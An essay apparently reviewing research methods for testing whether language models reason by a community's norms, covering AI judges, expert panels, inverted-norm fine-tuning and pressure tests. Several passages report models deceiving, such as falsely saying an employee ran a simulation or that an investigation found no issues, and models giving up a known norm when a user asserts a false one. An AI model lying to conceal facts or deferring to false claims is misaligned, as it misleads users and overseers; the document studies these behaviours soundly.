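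Using several AI judges together does not reliably solve the problem. In Feng and colleagues' study, the combined judges had an average tau of −0.067. But *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites an earlier study in which three models together agreed with clinicians better than the clinicians agreed with each other. An average of three scores can match a typical clinician better than a colleague's score does without reflecting deeper understanding, because averaging reduces random error. The same paper cites a mental-health study with very little agreement, and suggests that the study's ten-point scale and broad criteria may be the reason.

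In law, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compares three older open models with one legal expert on material from ten cases. That design can measure agreement with that one expert but not with the legal profession as a whole.

### Shared verdicts, different reasons

An AI judge may give the same verdict as experts but for a different reason. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI judges can detect when an answer to a patient leaves out something important for safety. The study used 540 answers that clinicians had annotated and another 1,281 for which clinicians had written criteria. The judges were Llama 3.3, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM, a medically trained model.

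In the comparisons the researchers count as valid, an AI judge given one complete and one incomplete answer would score the incomplete one lower 49% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians using these judges to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have to read at least 90% of all answers. OpenBioLLM's medical training gave it no advantage over the other judges.

When the AI judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, the judge's reason matched the clinician's main concern 25% of the time, partly overlapped with it 45% of the time and was entirely different 30% of the time. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead listed as missing the symptoms that should make the woman stop and the conditions that rule out the exercise, such as pre-eclampsia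 (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). Both concerns are sensible, but a developer who followed the judge's feedback would have made the answer longer without adding the clinician's warning.

These percentages are rough because they also depend on an AI judge. GPT-5 Mini sorted the reasons into the three groups, and for the second set of answers, a model also decided which of the clinicians' criteria each answer met. Still, verdicts can easily match by chance when one verdict is much more common than the others, and 77% of the answers in the second set counted as incomplete. The same doubt applies to Gerard and Volkova's check of their AI judges, because it compared only verdicts. A study that uses an AI judge should report how often the judge would have matched the experts by always giving the most common verdict, and should have experts read a sample of the judge's reasons.

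### Criteria that experts can't write down

A natural remedy is to ask the experts for their criteria and give those to the judge. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried something similar with nine experts, three from language technology and six from the IT industry. The experts had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents, rating technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, the need for the product, market size and competitive advantage. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, how they assign scores and their reasoning on a few examples.

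The researchers then tried three ways of making Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, score new proposals as each expert had. The first put a few of the expert's scores in the prompt, and the second fine-tuned the model on them with low-rank adapters. The third was model editing, which changes selected weights to insert a particular piece of knowledge while disturbing the rest as little as possible. They tested the editing with three descriptions of the expert: background alone, background plus the written criteria, and background plus both the criteria and the example reasoning. The table gives the percentage of scores that exactly matched the expert's, and the last two columns show the change in percentage points from the edited model with background alone.

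| Expert | Unadapted | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuned | Edited, background only | Criteria added | Criteria and reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 31.9 | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 2.3 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 23.3 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 9.4 | 30.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | 21.5 | 22.8 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| F | 15.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
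| G | 15.0 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 31.7 | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 14.4 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 34.4 | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 14.3 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 38.6 | −4.3 | −12.9 |

No approach was best for every expert. The unadapted model already matched a third of expert A's scores but almost none of expert C's. The written criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, raised it for one and made no difference for another. Many of these changes were only a few points on small test sets. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence that the criteria did harm is weak. But they clearly didn't bring the large improvement expected if the experts had written down what they actually do.

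Lin and colleagues explain this by suggesting that much of expert judgement is tacit, as Collins would expect of physicists who know which papers to ignore without having a formal reason. They also mention a simpler possibility, that the experts were rationalising, since they wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals. A third possibility is that model editing was the wrong method. It is meant for changing facts, such as who holds an office, and a scoring standard isn't much like a fact. The study did not try putting the criteria in the prompt, which is how most people would use them.

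The results for each dimension need similar caution. Across all the edited versions, the model matched 36% of the experts' scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. The researchers attribute the difference to the outside knowledge and value judgements that some dimensions require, but the model matched 34% of the scores for market size, which also seems to need outside knowledge. Random guessing on a five-point scale would match 20%, so a 4% match rate suggests that the model was regularly using a different part of the scale from the experts. This is a calibration problem and may have little to do with tacit knowledge.

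The other studies give some support to the general point. GPT-4 was no better at spotting biased sentences when given Wikipedia's policy. In DeLucia and colleagues' study, more detailed scoring sheets led the judges to flag more answers but did not help them tell incomplete answers from complete ones.

Scoring sheets can still be useful. In the counselling study, the AI judges ranked the two versions correctly on most of the specific criteria but failed on the overall score. A scoring sheet can direct a judge's attention to the right questions, but it may leave out something every member of the community knows. Suppose a jurist writes that an extra payment on a loan is forbidden if the parties agreed to it beforehand. A borrower then repays a tenth more than he borrowed. Nobody had mentioned the extra payment, but everyone in his family always adds a tenth. Some jurists would treat such a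 firm custom as an agreement, and the jurist who wrote the rule might be one of them but never have thought to say so.

Researchers can look for such omissions before they rely on a scoring sheet. Experts would first compare pairs of new answers without the sheet and mark the sentence that decided each comparison. Some weeks later, they would score the same answers with the sheet. If the answer an expert preferred gets the lower score, either the sheet lacks a criterion or the expert has changed her mind, and the marked sentence should help to show which. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that direct comparisons are more accurate than scoring sheets in fields that require a lot of expertise. Their own design is a reasonable compromise because it asks for direct comparisons on each of five questions.

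### Averaging the experts or reporting their disagreement

All these tests treat the experts' judgement as the standard, but the experts themselves often disagree. In the medical study, weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the criteria and only 0.09 for ease of checking. In the counselling study, the intraclass correlation for a single expert was .20 to .26 on four of the five scores, and .03 on how well the counsellor softened the client's resistance to change. (The simulated clients hardly resisted, so there was little to judge.)

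The case for averaging rests on a standard formula. If one expert's scores have reliability $r$, the average of $n$ experts' scores has reliability

$$R_n=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For $r$ between .20 and .26, three such experts would give a reliability of only about .43 to .51, nine give about .69 to .76, and all fifteen would give .79 to .84. Kiuchi and colleagues report the last range for averaged ratings, but note that it is only descriptive because the typical session had nine ratings. Averaging is therefore very worthwhile if the experts are all trying to measure the same thing and miss it in different directions.

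Whether they are can be put more exactly. Expert $j$'s score for answer $i$ has four parts:

$$x_{ij}=q_i+b_j+d_{ij}+e_{ij}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on which the experts agree, $b_j$ is how generous expert $j$ is in general, $d_{ij}$ is expert $j$'s settled disagreement with the others about answer $i$, and $e_{ij}$ is chance, such as a moment's inattention. Averaging across experts shrinks the last three terms alike. This usefully reduces the noise in $e_{ij}$, but it may also hide a rival view of the norm in $d_{ij}$.

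Lin and colleagues argue that much disagreement is of this kind and that researchers should represent it. If five of ten jurists forbid a contract and rate it 1 out of 5, while the other five allow it and rate it 5, the average is 3. A model that called the contract doubtful would come closest to the average, although none of the ten holds that view. In a tradition with several schools of law, calling it doubtful would plainly misread the norm. Researchers should then report which half of the panel forbade the contract.

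Reporting every view has its own drawbacks. If three experts in a panel of nine hold a view, the share in the whole profession could be from under 10% to 70%. Some minority verdicts are also mistakes, and listing them as views would make them look like schools of thought.

Separating $d_{ij}$ from $e_{ij}$ requires a second round of ratings. If an expert departs from her own earlier scores about as much as from her colleagues', the disagreement is mostly chance, and averaging loses little. If she repeats her scores and still differs from the others, the disagreement is worth reporting. Lin and colleagues asked their experts to score some proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. They don't say how many scores this covers, and since all the percentages are multiples of an eighth, it could be as few as eight. If the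 figure held up, the 46% agreement between model and expert in the earlier table would look better, because the model would match the expert at least as often as the expert matches her own earlier scores.

Experts can also read each other's reasons after giving their blind verdicts. An expert who overlooked a condition in the contract will probably say so, while one from another school of thought will not change her ruling.

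### Who may speak for the community

The formula for averaging can't show whether the right people are on the panel. The counselling experts came partly from professional networks for motivational interviewing, and some co-authored the study. Eleven of the fifteen had at least ten years' experience, but they received no common training in the rating scales. Their average rating reflects what experienced counsellors think of a session. A team formally trained to code motivational interviewing might be stricter about the method.

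Feng and colleagues' panel was larger and spread over 36 states, but it was far from a random sample. OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection and paid the participants, and 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and one of them analysed the data without knowing which system was which. About half the judges already had OpenEvidence accounts. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 34 percentage points among account holders and by 23 points among the others, so the mix of judges affected the size of the result but not its direction. Account holders may have got used to its way of answering, or physicians who like such answers may be more likely to sign up.

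Feng and colleagues also discuss an earlier study that found the opposite, with general models outperforming specialised tools. In that study, 12 physicians from one institution scored answers one at a time on a fixed scale, and the questions came from a different source. Because the two studies differ in so many ways, nobody can yet say how much of the contradiction is due to the choice of physicians.

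Senior scholars have the most authority to say what the norm is, particularly in a tradition that lets them rule on it, but they may be further from everyday cases. Ordinary practitioners know how their colleagues handle a tired patient or an impatient client, but common practice includes shortcuts that the profession would not defend. A panel of senior scholars is therefore better for testing whether a model meets the profession's standard, and a broad sample of practitioners is better for testing whether it judges as the profession usually does. A study with both groups could report their results separately to show how much the two sets of judgments differ.

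People affected by a practice have a different kind of knowledge from experts. Wikipedia is written for readers, so Ashkinaze and colleagues describe a possible trade-off between satisfying readers and satisfying editors, instead of treating the crowdworkers as poor substitutes for editors. A reader can say whether a paragraph sounds biased to her, but usually not whether it gives each view the weight that the sources justify. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) makes a similar point about dietetics and mental health, where an average user may not notice an inaccuracy or know why a dietary restriction matters.

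Some norms, though, refer to the affected person's experience. Motivational interviewing requires the counsellor to respect the client's freedom to choose, and a client knows better than any expert whether she felt pushed. Kiuchi and colleagues could not ask their clients, who were simulated and whom the experts rated only 4.65 out of 10 for naturalness. A study with real clients should report their answers beside the experts' ratings, as evidence about that one norm. Averaging the two would hide cases where an expert admires the technique but the client felt pushed.

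## Tests of reasoning and action

Experts can judge only what the test questions bring out, so researchers need cases that a model can't answer correctly from the community's vocabulary alone. Researchers can also vary an answer's wording and its ruling separately to see which affects the experts' ratings.

### Changing the case

The invented cases below all derive from the brothers' loan.

| Change | Case | Jurists' likely answer |
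|---|---|---|
| New setting, none of the usual words | A neighbour hands over ten sacks of wheat, and they agree that eleven will come back after the harvest | Forbidden |
| Decisive fact changed | The borrower repays what he owes and adds a present nobody asked for | Allowed |
| Irrelevant fact changed | The borrower is a cousin and the shop sells bread | Forbidden |
| Outside the norm's scope | The brother buys flour with the loan and sells it to customers for a little extra | Allowed |
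| False norm in the question | The user adds that scholars let relatives charge each other a small increase | Forbidden |
| Action instead of opinion | The lender asks for a repayment schedule and lists the agreed extra among the figures | Raise the problem before adding the sum |

A model that forbids any case that mentions a loan and something extra would get the wheat, the present and the flour wrong, and one that agrees with whatever the user asserts would fail when the user invokes the scholars. Jurists should write the cases and settle the answers before any model is tested, because a detail that looks trivial to a programmer may matter to a jurist. These cases also test what the model writes by itself, unlike a comparison of the probabilities it assigns to two ready-made answers with matched vocabulary.

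When two cases differ in one fact and have opposite answers, it is best to score them as a pair and count the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. A model that always forbids gets half of the cases right but none of the pairs. A model that gets 80% of the cases right may get anywhere from 60% to 80% of the pairs right, so the score on individual cases doesn't show how often the changed fact changed the model's verdict.

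Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022), in *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, built such pairs automatically from Moral Stories, a collection in which crowdworkers had written a norm, an action that follows it and an action that breaks it. A program inverted the norms. For example, "Not tipping your server is rude" became "You should not tip your server", so leaving a tip changed from right to wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned several language models to decide whether an action was right by the accompanying norm. The models are long obsolete, but their errors are still instructive.

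| Model and training norms | Accuracy, original norms | Accuracy, inverted norms |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, original | 78.0% | 22.1% |
| DistilBERT, inverted | 23.6% | 77.0% |
| DistilBERT, all versions together | 70.0% | 65.1% |
| ALBERT, original | 94.2% | 45.5% |
| ALBERT, inverted | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| ALBERT, all versions together | 90.8% | 88.1% |

After training on one set of norms, both models did worse than guessing (50%) on the opposite set. Kiehne and colleagues conclude that the models had internalised some of the training norms. If a model ignored the norm and judged only the action, every answer that was right under the original norm would be wrong under the inverted one, so its two scores would add up to 100%. The scores of DistilBERT, the weaker model, add up to 100.1%. It had probably learned that tipping is good and made almost no use of the norm it was given. ALBERT's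 scores add up to 139.7%, so it must have judged at least 39.7% of the actions correctly under both norms.

Training on all the versions together, including a third set of the form "it is okay to tip your server", removed most of the problem. In that data, leaving a tip has no fixed answer, so the model has to use the stated norm. Developers who want a model to follow a community's reasoning could likewise train it on contrast cases, as long as they save other cases for the test. But no real subgroup supplied these norms. A real community's norms depend on one another, and few communities reverse the majority's rules one by one.

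The researchers also divided the task into two steps. One program decided whether the norm required, forbade or merely allowed a behaviour, and another decided whether the action was an example of that behaviour. When the second program had no training on the stories, the two together scored 78% on the original norms and 77% on the inverted ones. Asking a fine-tuned model to do the two steps separately would show whether it had misread the norm or the facts.

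### A false norm in the question

A model may know a norm and still drop it when someone states the opposite. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. The norms came from the Cultural Atlas, a published set of country profiles, and a language model wrote the situations. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present. According to the profile, the host should put it aside and open it later. The prompt gave either the country alone, the country and the documented norm, or the country and a false statement that people open gifts immediately.

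Three models gave advice in their own words, and two AI judges decided whether the advice fitted the documented norm. The table shows the percentage of answers that fitted the norm fully.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country nor norm | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
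| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

Adding the false norm lowered the models' scores by 32 to 47 percentage points compared with the country alone. When the models had to choose between two ready-made options, they picked the documented behaviour only 29–44% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The models retained the right norm. The researchers blocked Llama's and Gemma's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words, to the false statement while the models wrote their answers. The share of fitting answers rose from 18% to 58% in Llama and from 14% to 67% in Gemma, almost exactly the shares when no norm was stated. True and false norms also took effect at the same layers. Arif and colleagues infer that the models do little to check a stated norm against what they have learned about the country.

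They also conclude that models choose the documented behaviour far more often than they produce it. Given only the country, the models chose correctly in 76–87% of cases but gave fitting advice in 58–75%. However, these choice scores are not corrected for guessing. The correction used for the Dennett experts leaves little gap, since it lowers the three choice scores to about 51%, 67% and 75%, and the corresponding advice scores are 58%, 63% and 75%.

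They also found that when the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other countries. This matters for choosing test cases, because a study of a community with norms similar to those of the five countries could easily credit fine-tuning with judgements that the baseline already made.

A model is sometimes right to defer to the user. Someone who mentions that his family opens presents at once is supplying a fact, and a good adviser would use it. In the brothers' case, a firm local custom might affect the ruling. The statement in the test therefore has to be one that members would call false rather than a local exception. Country profiles are a rough guide to which statements qualify. The human annotators who checked the AI judges saw the documented norm, so they could confirm that an answer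 matched the profile, but their check didn't test whether the profile was right about Indonesia.

### Where a norm stops

Models can also apply a norm to people it doesn't bind. In *SCOPEBENCH*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 existing models using 2,348 norms from 49 countries and 975 that they count as universal, such as the ban on torture. One of the local norms is the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, because this recalls a funeral rite.

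The results depended heavily on the question format. When the models labelled each norm as universal or specific to a culture, none labelled more than 8% of the local norms universal. The researchers then asked separately, for each of four countries, whether the norm was specifically tied to that country's culture. The worst model answered yes for at least one wrong country on 33% of the local norms. The opposite error, treating a universal norm as a local custom, reached 70% in the labelling task but stayed below 2% with separate questions. Using only one format could have made either error look like the main one, depending on the format chosen.

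The 33% probably exaggerates the problem, because neighbouring countries share customs. People in Japan also avoid standing chopsticks upright in rice, so the answer key would mark a model wrong for correctly accepting Japan. Consistent with this, all 21 models wrongly accepted countries from the same region more often than distant ones.

Liang and colleagues then had the models assess statements that misstated where a norm applies. GPT-5.5 wrote the statements and classified the replies. It counted 2–17% of replies as harmful when the statement presented a local norm as a universal duty, and 44–87% when it presented a universal norm as a local custom. "Harmful" is a strong label, since it includes replies that merely accepted the statement as accurate. A model can agree that the ban on torture is one country's norm without denying that it applies elsewhere.

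Six models had labelled at least 97% of the norms correctly, yet 40–42% of their replies to these statements counted as harmful, so accurate labelling did not guarantee harmless replies. Across all 21 models, the correlation between labelling accuracy and the share of harmful replies was only 0.09, though with so few models the true correlation could be as high as 0.5.

None of this measures the effect of training on one community's texts. Such training could plausibly lead a model to apply norms too widely, since nearly every training question comes from someone the norms bind. The needless Islamic framing that Sencar and colleagues' experts complained about may be an example. A simple test is to present the same question as coming from a member, an outsider and a follower of another school. For example, the jurists can decide beforehand whether the model should simply calculate the interest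 on a car loan for a man who says he isn't Muslim.

### From a rule to an action

Nguyen and colleagues came closer to testing action with the models they had trained on Reddit's rules about fairness or on inverted versions of them. First, the models read 1,819 situations from outside the training data and wrote a rule of thumb and an action for each. GPT-5 mini, which had also written the inverted rules, judged whether the answer agreed with the reference norm and whether the action followed from the model's own rule. Adding up the published shares gives these figures:

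| Model | Training | Agrees with reference norm | Action follows own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | None (baseline) | 92% | 99% |
| LLaMA | Ordinary rules | 83% | 75% |
| LLaMA | Inverted rules | 36% | 82% |
| Qwen | None (baseline) | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen | Ordinary rules | 83% | 66% |
| Qwen | Inverted rules | 50% | 88% |
| Pixtral | None (baseline) | 54% | 85% |
| Pixtral | Ordinary rules | 66% | 54% |
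| Pixtral | Inverted rules | 33% | 86% |

With the inverted rules, 64% of LLaMA's answers disagreed with the reference norm, and in nearly all of these the action followed the rule the model had stated. A model can therefore act consistently on a rule that isn't the community's, so a test has to check the stated rule against the community's norms as well as whether the action follows it.

In all three models, actions followed the stated rule least often after training on the community's own norms. This result would be expected if the models had learned to recite rules without using them, but the measurement is too weak to establish that. A second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same answers, and the two judges' agreement on whether the action followed the rule was only 0.25 (kappa), compared with 0.75 on agreement with the reference norm. The training actions for the community's own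 norms were also shorter, averaging seven words, compared with 26 for the inverted norms. A model trained on the shorter actions may have written actions too brief for a judge to connect with the rule.

In the second test, which was closer to behaviour, the models chose between two actions in 100 dilemmas, all variations on two situations. In one, an assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from someone close. In the other, an administrator finds that favouritism decided who was selected. In one variation, an employee called Dave was mining cryptocurrency. The original LLaMA chose to reveal this, while the version with the inverted rules chose to say that he was running a simulation, to protect his privacy and spare him disciplinary action.

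Privacy and boundaries are both respectable reasons for withholding information in many cases. The phrase "set clear boundary", which is also used to justify withholding information in this version's answers, normally appears in advice on protecting oneself or others. In their results, the researchers say only that the model "potentially" repurposes the language of boundaries. For Pixtral, they list the same phrase as typical of answers that followed the norm. Counting the phrase would therefore not show whether a model had concealed anything.

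Some of the norm-breaking vocabulary also came from GPT-5 mini, which wrote the training data. It was asked for "strategic self-protection or reputation management", and the word "reputation" occurred 1,303 times in 2,894 training examples. "Protect reputation" became the typical norm-breaking phrase in all three fine-tuned models. They had learned GPT-5 mini's portrayal of a cynical Reddit user, and real ones may write differently. The researchers acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effects of style from those of the norms.

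When asked about an investigation in which executives had intervened, all three versions of Qwen, including the untrained baseline, chose the false statement that the investigation had found no issues. Anyone who tested only the version with the inverted rules might have blamed the training. The untrained version gave the reason that it should report the official status and avoid breaching confidentiality. The researchers labelled this self-interest, although their category for rules and professional boundaries seems to fit at least as well.

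No member of the communities concerned judged any of the answers, although an auditor could have said which label was right. AI judges scored the first test, and two of the researchers coded the reasons in the second. The study is also inconsistent about which choice is correct. In the design, the researchers describe concealment as the safe choice and disclosure as what the Reddit norm demands, but in discussing the results they treat concealment as the harmful choice. They also cite evidence that people judge those who reveal secrets more harshly than those who keep them. Before such a test, community members should decide each dilemma, and researchers should drop those on which the members disagree.

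The prompt asked for the action first and the reason second, so the written reason could not have guided the choice. To test whether a model acts on the rules it states, researchers could ask it in one conversation what an auditor should do after discovering improper pressure. In a new conversation that doesn't mention the rule, they would give it the case file and ask it to write the email to a junior colleague. Experts would then read the email without seeing the rule the model stated.

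### How firmly a trained norm holds

In Nguyen and colleagues' dilemmas, system prompts overrode the training in both directions. One prompt told the model that it must choose the truth over keeping a secret, and the other told it to protect the user and "Lie if necessary." Obedience to such blunt orders reveals little about how a model would respond to milder pressure. Under the hostile prompt, the LLaMA version trained on the ordinary rules still cited safety rules in 15% of its answers, but that is only three answers out of 20.

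Stronger evidence that a model has learned a norm would be that it applies the norm to cases unlike its training examples and keeps to it when challenged. Arif and colleagues found some evidence on both by fine-tuning models on examples whose prompts contained a false norm. Afterwards, 85–93% of the answers fitted the documented norm despite the false statement, and this also held for countries absent from the training data. The models did only slightly worse than before when the stated norm was true, which suggests that the improvement did not come from learning to contradict every norm in a prompt.

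The training and the test used the same kind of challenge, however. A model that has learned to resist a flat false statement may still give in to a user who argues. A fuller test would raise the pressure in steps:

1. The user asks about the loan.
2. The user disagrees with the ruling.
3. The user gives a plausible argument that families are an exception.
4. A system prompt asks the model to keep customers satisfied.
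5. A system prompt orders it to approve the contract.

Researchers could report the step at which the model changes its ruling, both for the trained norm and for one the baseline model already followed, such as refusing to help forge a signature. If the model abandons the trained norm at step 2 and the older one at step 5, the fine-tuning has had a fairly shallow effect. If the model changes its ruling at step 3, a jurist should read the argument, because some arguments for an exception are good.

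### Rating the words and the ruling separately

Even when the cases are well chosen, experts can give the benefit of the doubt to an answer in a familiar voice, or to a longer one, as may have happened in the Islamic-ethics comparison. A crossed design measures how much the voice affects their ratings. For each case, someone writes four answers of equal length, one for each combination of ruling (follows or breaks the norm) and wording (community or plain). The examples here are shortened, and the ratings are invented averages over many cases, on a scale from 1 to 7.

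| Ruling | Community wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the norm | "The agreed increase is *riba*, so it is not due." **6.1** | "He can ask back only what he lent." **5.6** |
| Breaks the norm | "The increase is a *hiba*, so it is permissible." **3.9** | "He can keep the small extra they agreed." **2.4** |

The effect of the ruling is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of the wording is the average difference between the columns:

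$$\text{ruling}=\frac{(6.1-3.9)+(5.6-2.4)}{2}=2.7,\qquad \text{wording}=\frac{(6.1-5.6)+(3.9-2.4)}{2}=1.0.$$

On average, these jurists care much more about the ruling than about the wording. But community wording raises the score of a wrong ruling by 1.5 points and that of a correct one by only 0.5. If a real panel behaved like this, its ratings would be least reliable when a fluent model made a mistake.

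No expert should see more than one version of a case, since comparing versions would reveal what the researchers had changed. With 40 cases and four groups of experts, each group can read ten cases in each version, rotating so that every version of every case gets a rating. The researchers then calculate the differences case by case. If wording raises the rating by about a point in nearly all 40 cases, that is much better evidence than a large effect in a few.

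### Splitting the gain from fine-tuning

The same arithmetic can divide up the improvement from fine-tuning. In another invented example, the panel rates the baseline's answers 3.6 on average and the fine-tuned model's 5.2, a gain of 1.6 points. An editor then puts the baseline's answers into the community's wording and the fine-tuned model's answers into ordinary assistant prose, without changing the advice or the reasons for it. A panel that hasn't seen the originals rates the new versions.

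| Source of the content | Assistant wording | Community wording |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Fine-tuned model | 4.3 | 5.2 |

Better content accounts for

$$\frac{(4.3-3.6)+(5.2-4.7)}{2}=0.6$$

points and wording for

$$\frac{(4.7-3.6)+(5.2-4.3)}{2}=1.0.$$

The two parts always add up to the whole gain, here 1.6. In an ordinary blind comparison, experts would have clearly preferred the fine-tuned model, but mostly for its prose. Some of the 0.6 gain from content may also reflect facts and practical tips rather than norms.

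The editor may write better or worse than the models do, which would affect the result if the editor reworded only two of the four sets of answers. The editor should therefore reword the other two as well, keeping each in its own style.

### When a rewrite changes the ruling

Changing some words also changes the content. *Riba* is by definition unlawful, so an editor who uses it for the payment in a baseline answer that allows the surplus either makes the answer incoherent or reverses its ruling. *Hiba* creates the opposite problem, because it means a gift, which nobody owes. Jurists should mark such terms in advance and decide which neutral expressions the editor may use. If no neutral expression exists, the wording is part of the ruling, and the case doesn't belong in this test.

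An editor who corrects answers while rewording them is a bigger danger, because the corrections are hard to notice. Suppose the editor repairs a wrong ruling in one of every five baseline answers while adding the community's vocabulary. In the earlier invented ratings, a correct ruling in community wording scored 2.2 points higher than a wrong one, so the baseline's average in that wording would rise from 4.7 to about 5.1. The apparent gain from content would fall from 0.6 to about 0.4, and the gain from wording would rise to about 1.2. The researchers would underestimate what the model had learned.

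Automatic rewriting makes such errors fairly often, as it did with Park and colleagues' Reddit comments. Kiehne and colleagues had an easier task because their program mostly had to replace a norm's verdict, and annotators accepted about 95% of a sample of its rewrites. One rejected rewrite was "It is ambitious to ignore someone after a one-night stand", in which the program had used "ambitious" as the opposite of "wrong".

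Someone therefore has to compare each rewrite with its original, and a scoring sheet in *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suits this job well. In their system, one model works out which norms apply to a situation and passes them to another model, which writes the answer. An AI judge scores the first model's norm from 0 to 4 against a reference norm. It checks whether the two have the same actor, action and direction (required or forbidden), and whether the important conditions and exceptions survive. It is instructed to ignore shared or similar wording, style, fluency and length, so a paraphrase can get full marks. A norm that misses or changes an important condition gets 2.

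In the example of the brothers' loan, a rewrite that shortened "He may keep nothing beyond what he lent if they agreed on it beforehand" to "He may keep nothing beyond what he lent" would get a 2. The sentences look almost alike, but the shorter sentence also forbids a present the borrower gives unasked, so the editor would have to revise it.

On one of the test sets, a trained version of the norm-writing model scored higher on text similarity than an untrained version with three examples in its prompt, but lower on this scoring sheet (0.831 against 0.852, on a scale from 0 to 1), so the sheet evidently measures something other than resemblance. No human checked these scores, but Zhang and colleagues had two annotators check a related measure, whether the final answers to 50 questions contained the reference norm. The AI judge and the annotators disagreed most about a model fine-tuned to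 answer directly. The judge found the norm in 64% of its answers, and the annotators found it in 55%. With 50 questions, that gap may be partly chance, but an AI judge that scores fine-tuned models too high would be a serious problem here, so experts should check at least a sample of its decisions.

An instruction for a panel of jurists could follow the same model: "Decide what this answer allows, requires and forbids, for whom and under what conditions, and compare that with your own ruling. Give no credit for Arabic terms, fluency or length, and do not mark down plain language." The crossed ratings would show how well the jurists had followed the instruction.

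Researchers should also report how many rewrites failed the check for each model. If the editor can't use the community's wording without changing the ruling in a third of the baseline's answers, but nearly all of the fine-tuned model's answers pass, the remaining baseline answers are no longer a fair sample. Dropping a case for both models when either rewrite fails keeps the comparison fair, but the result then covers only cases where the wording can change without changing the ruling.
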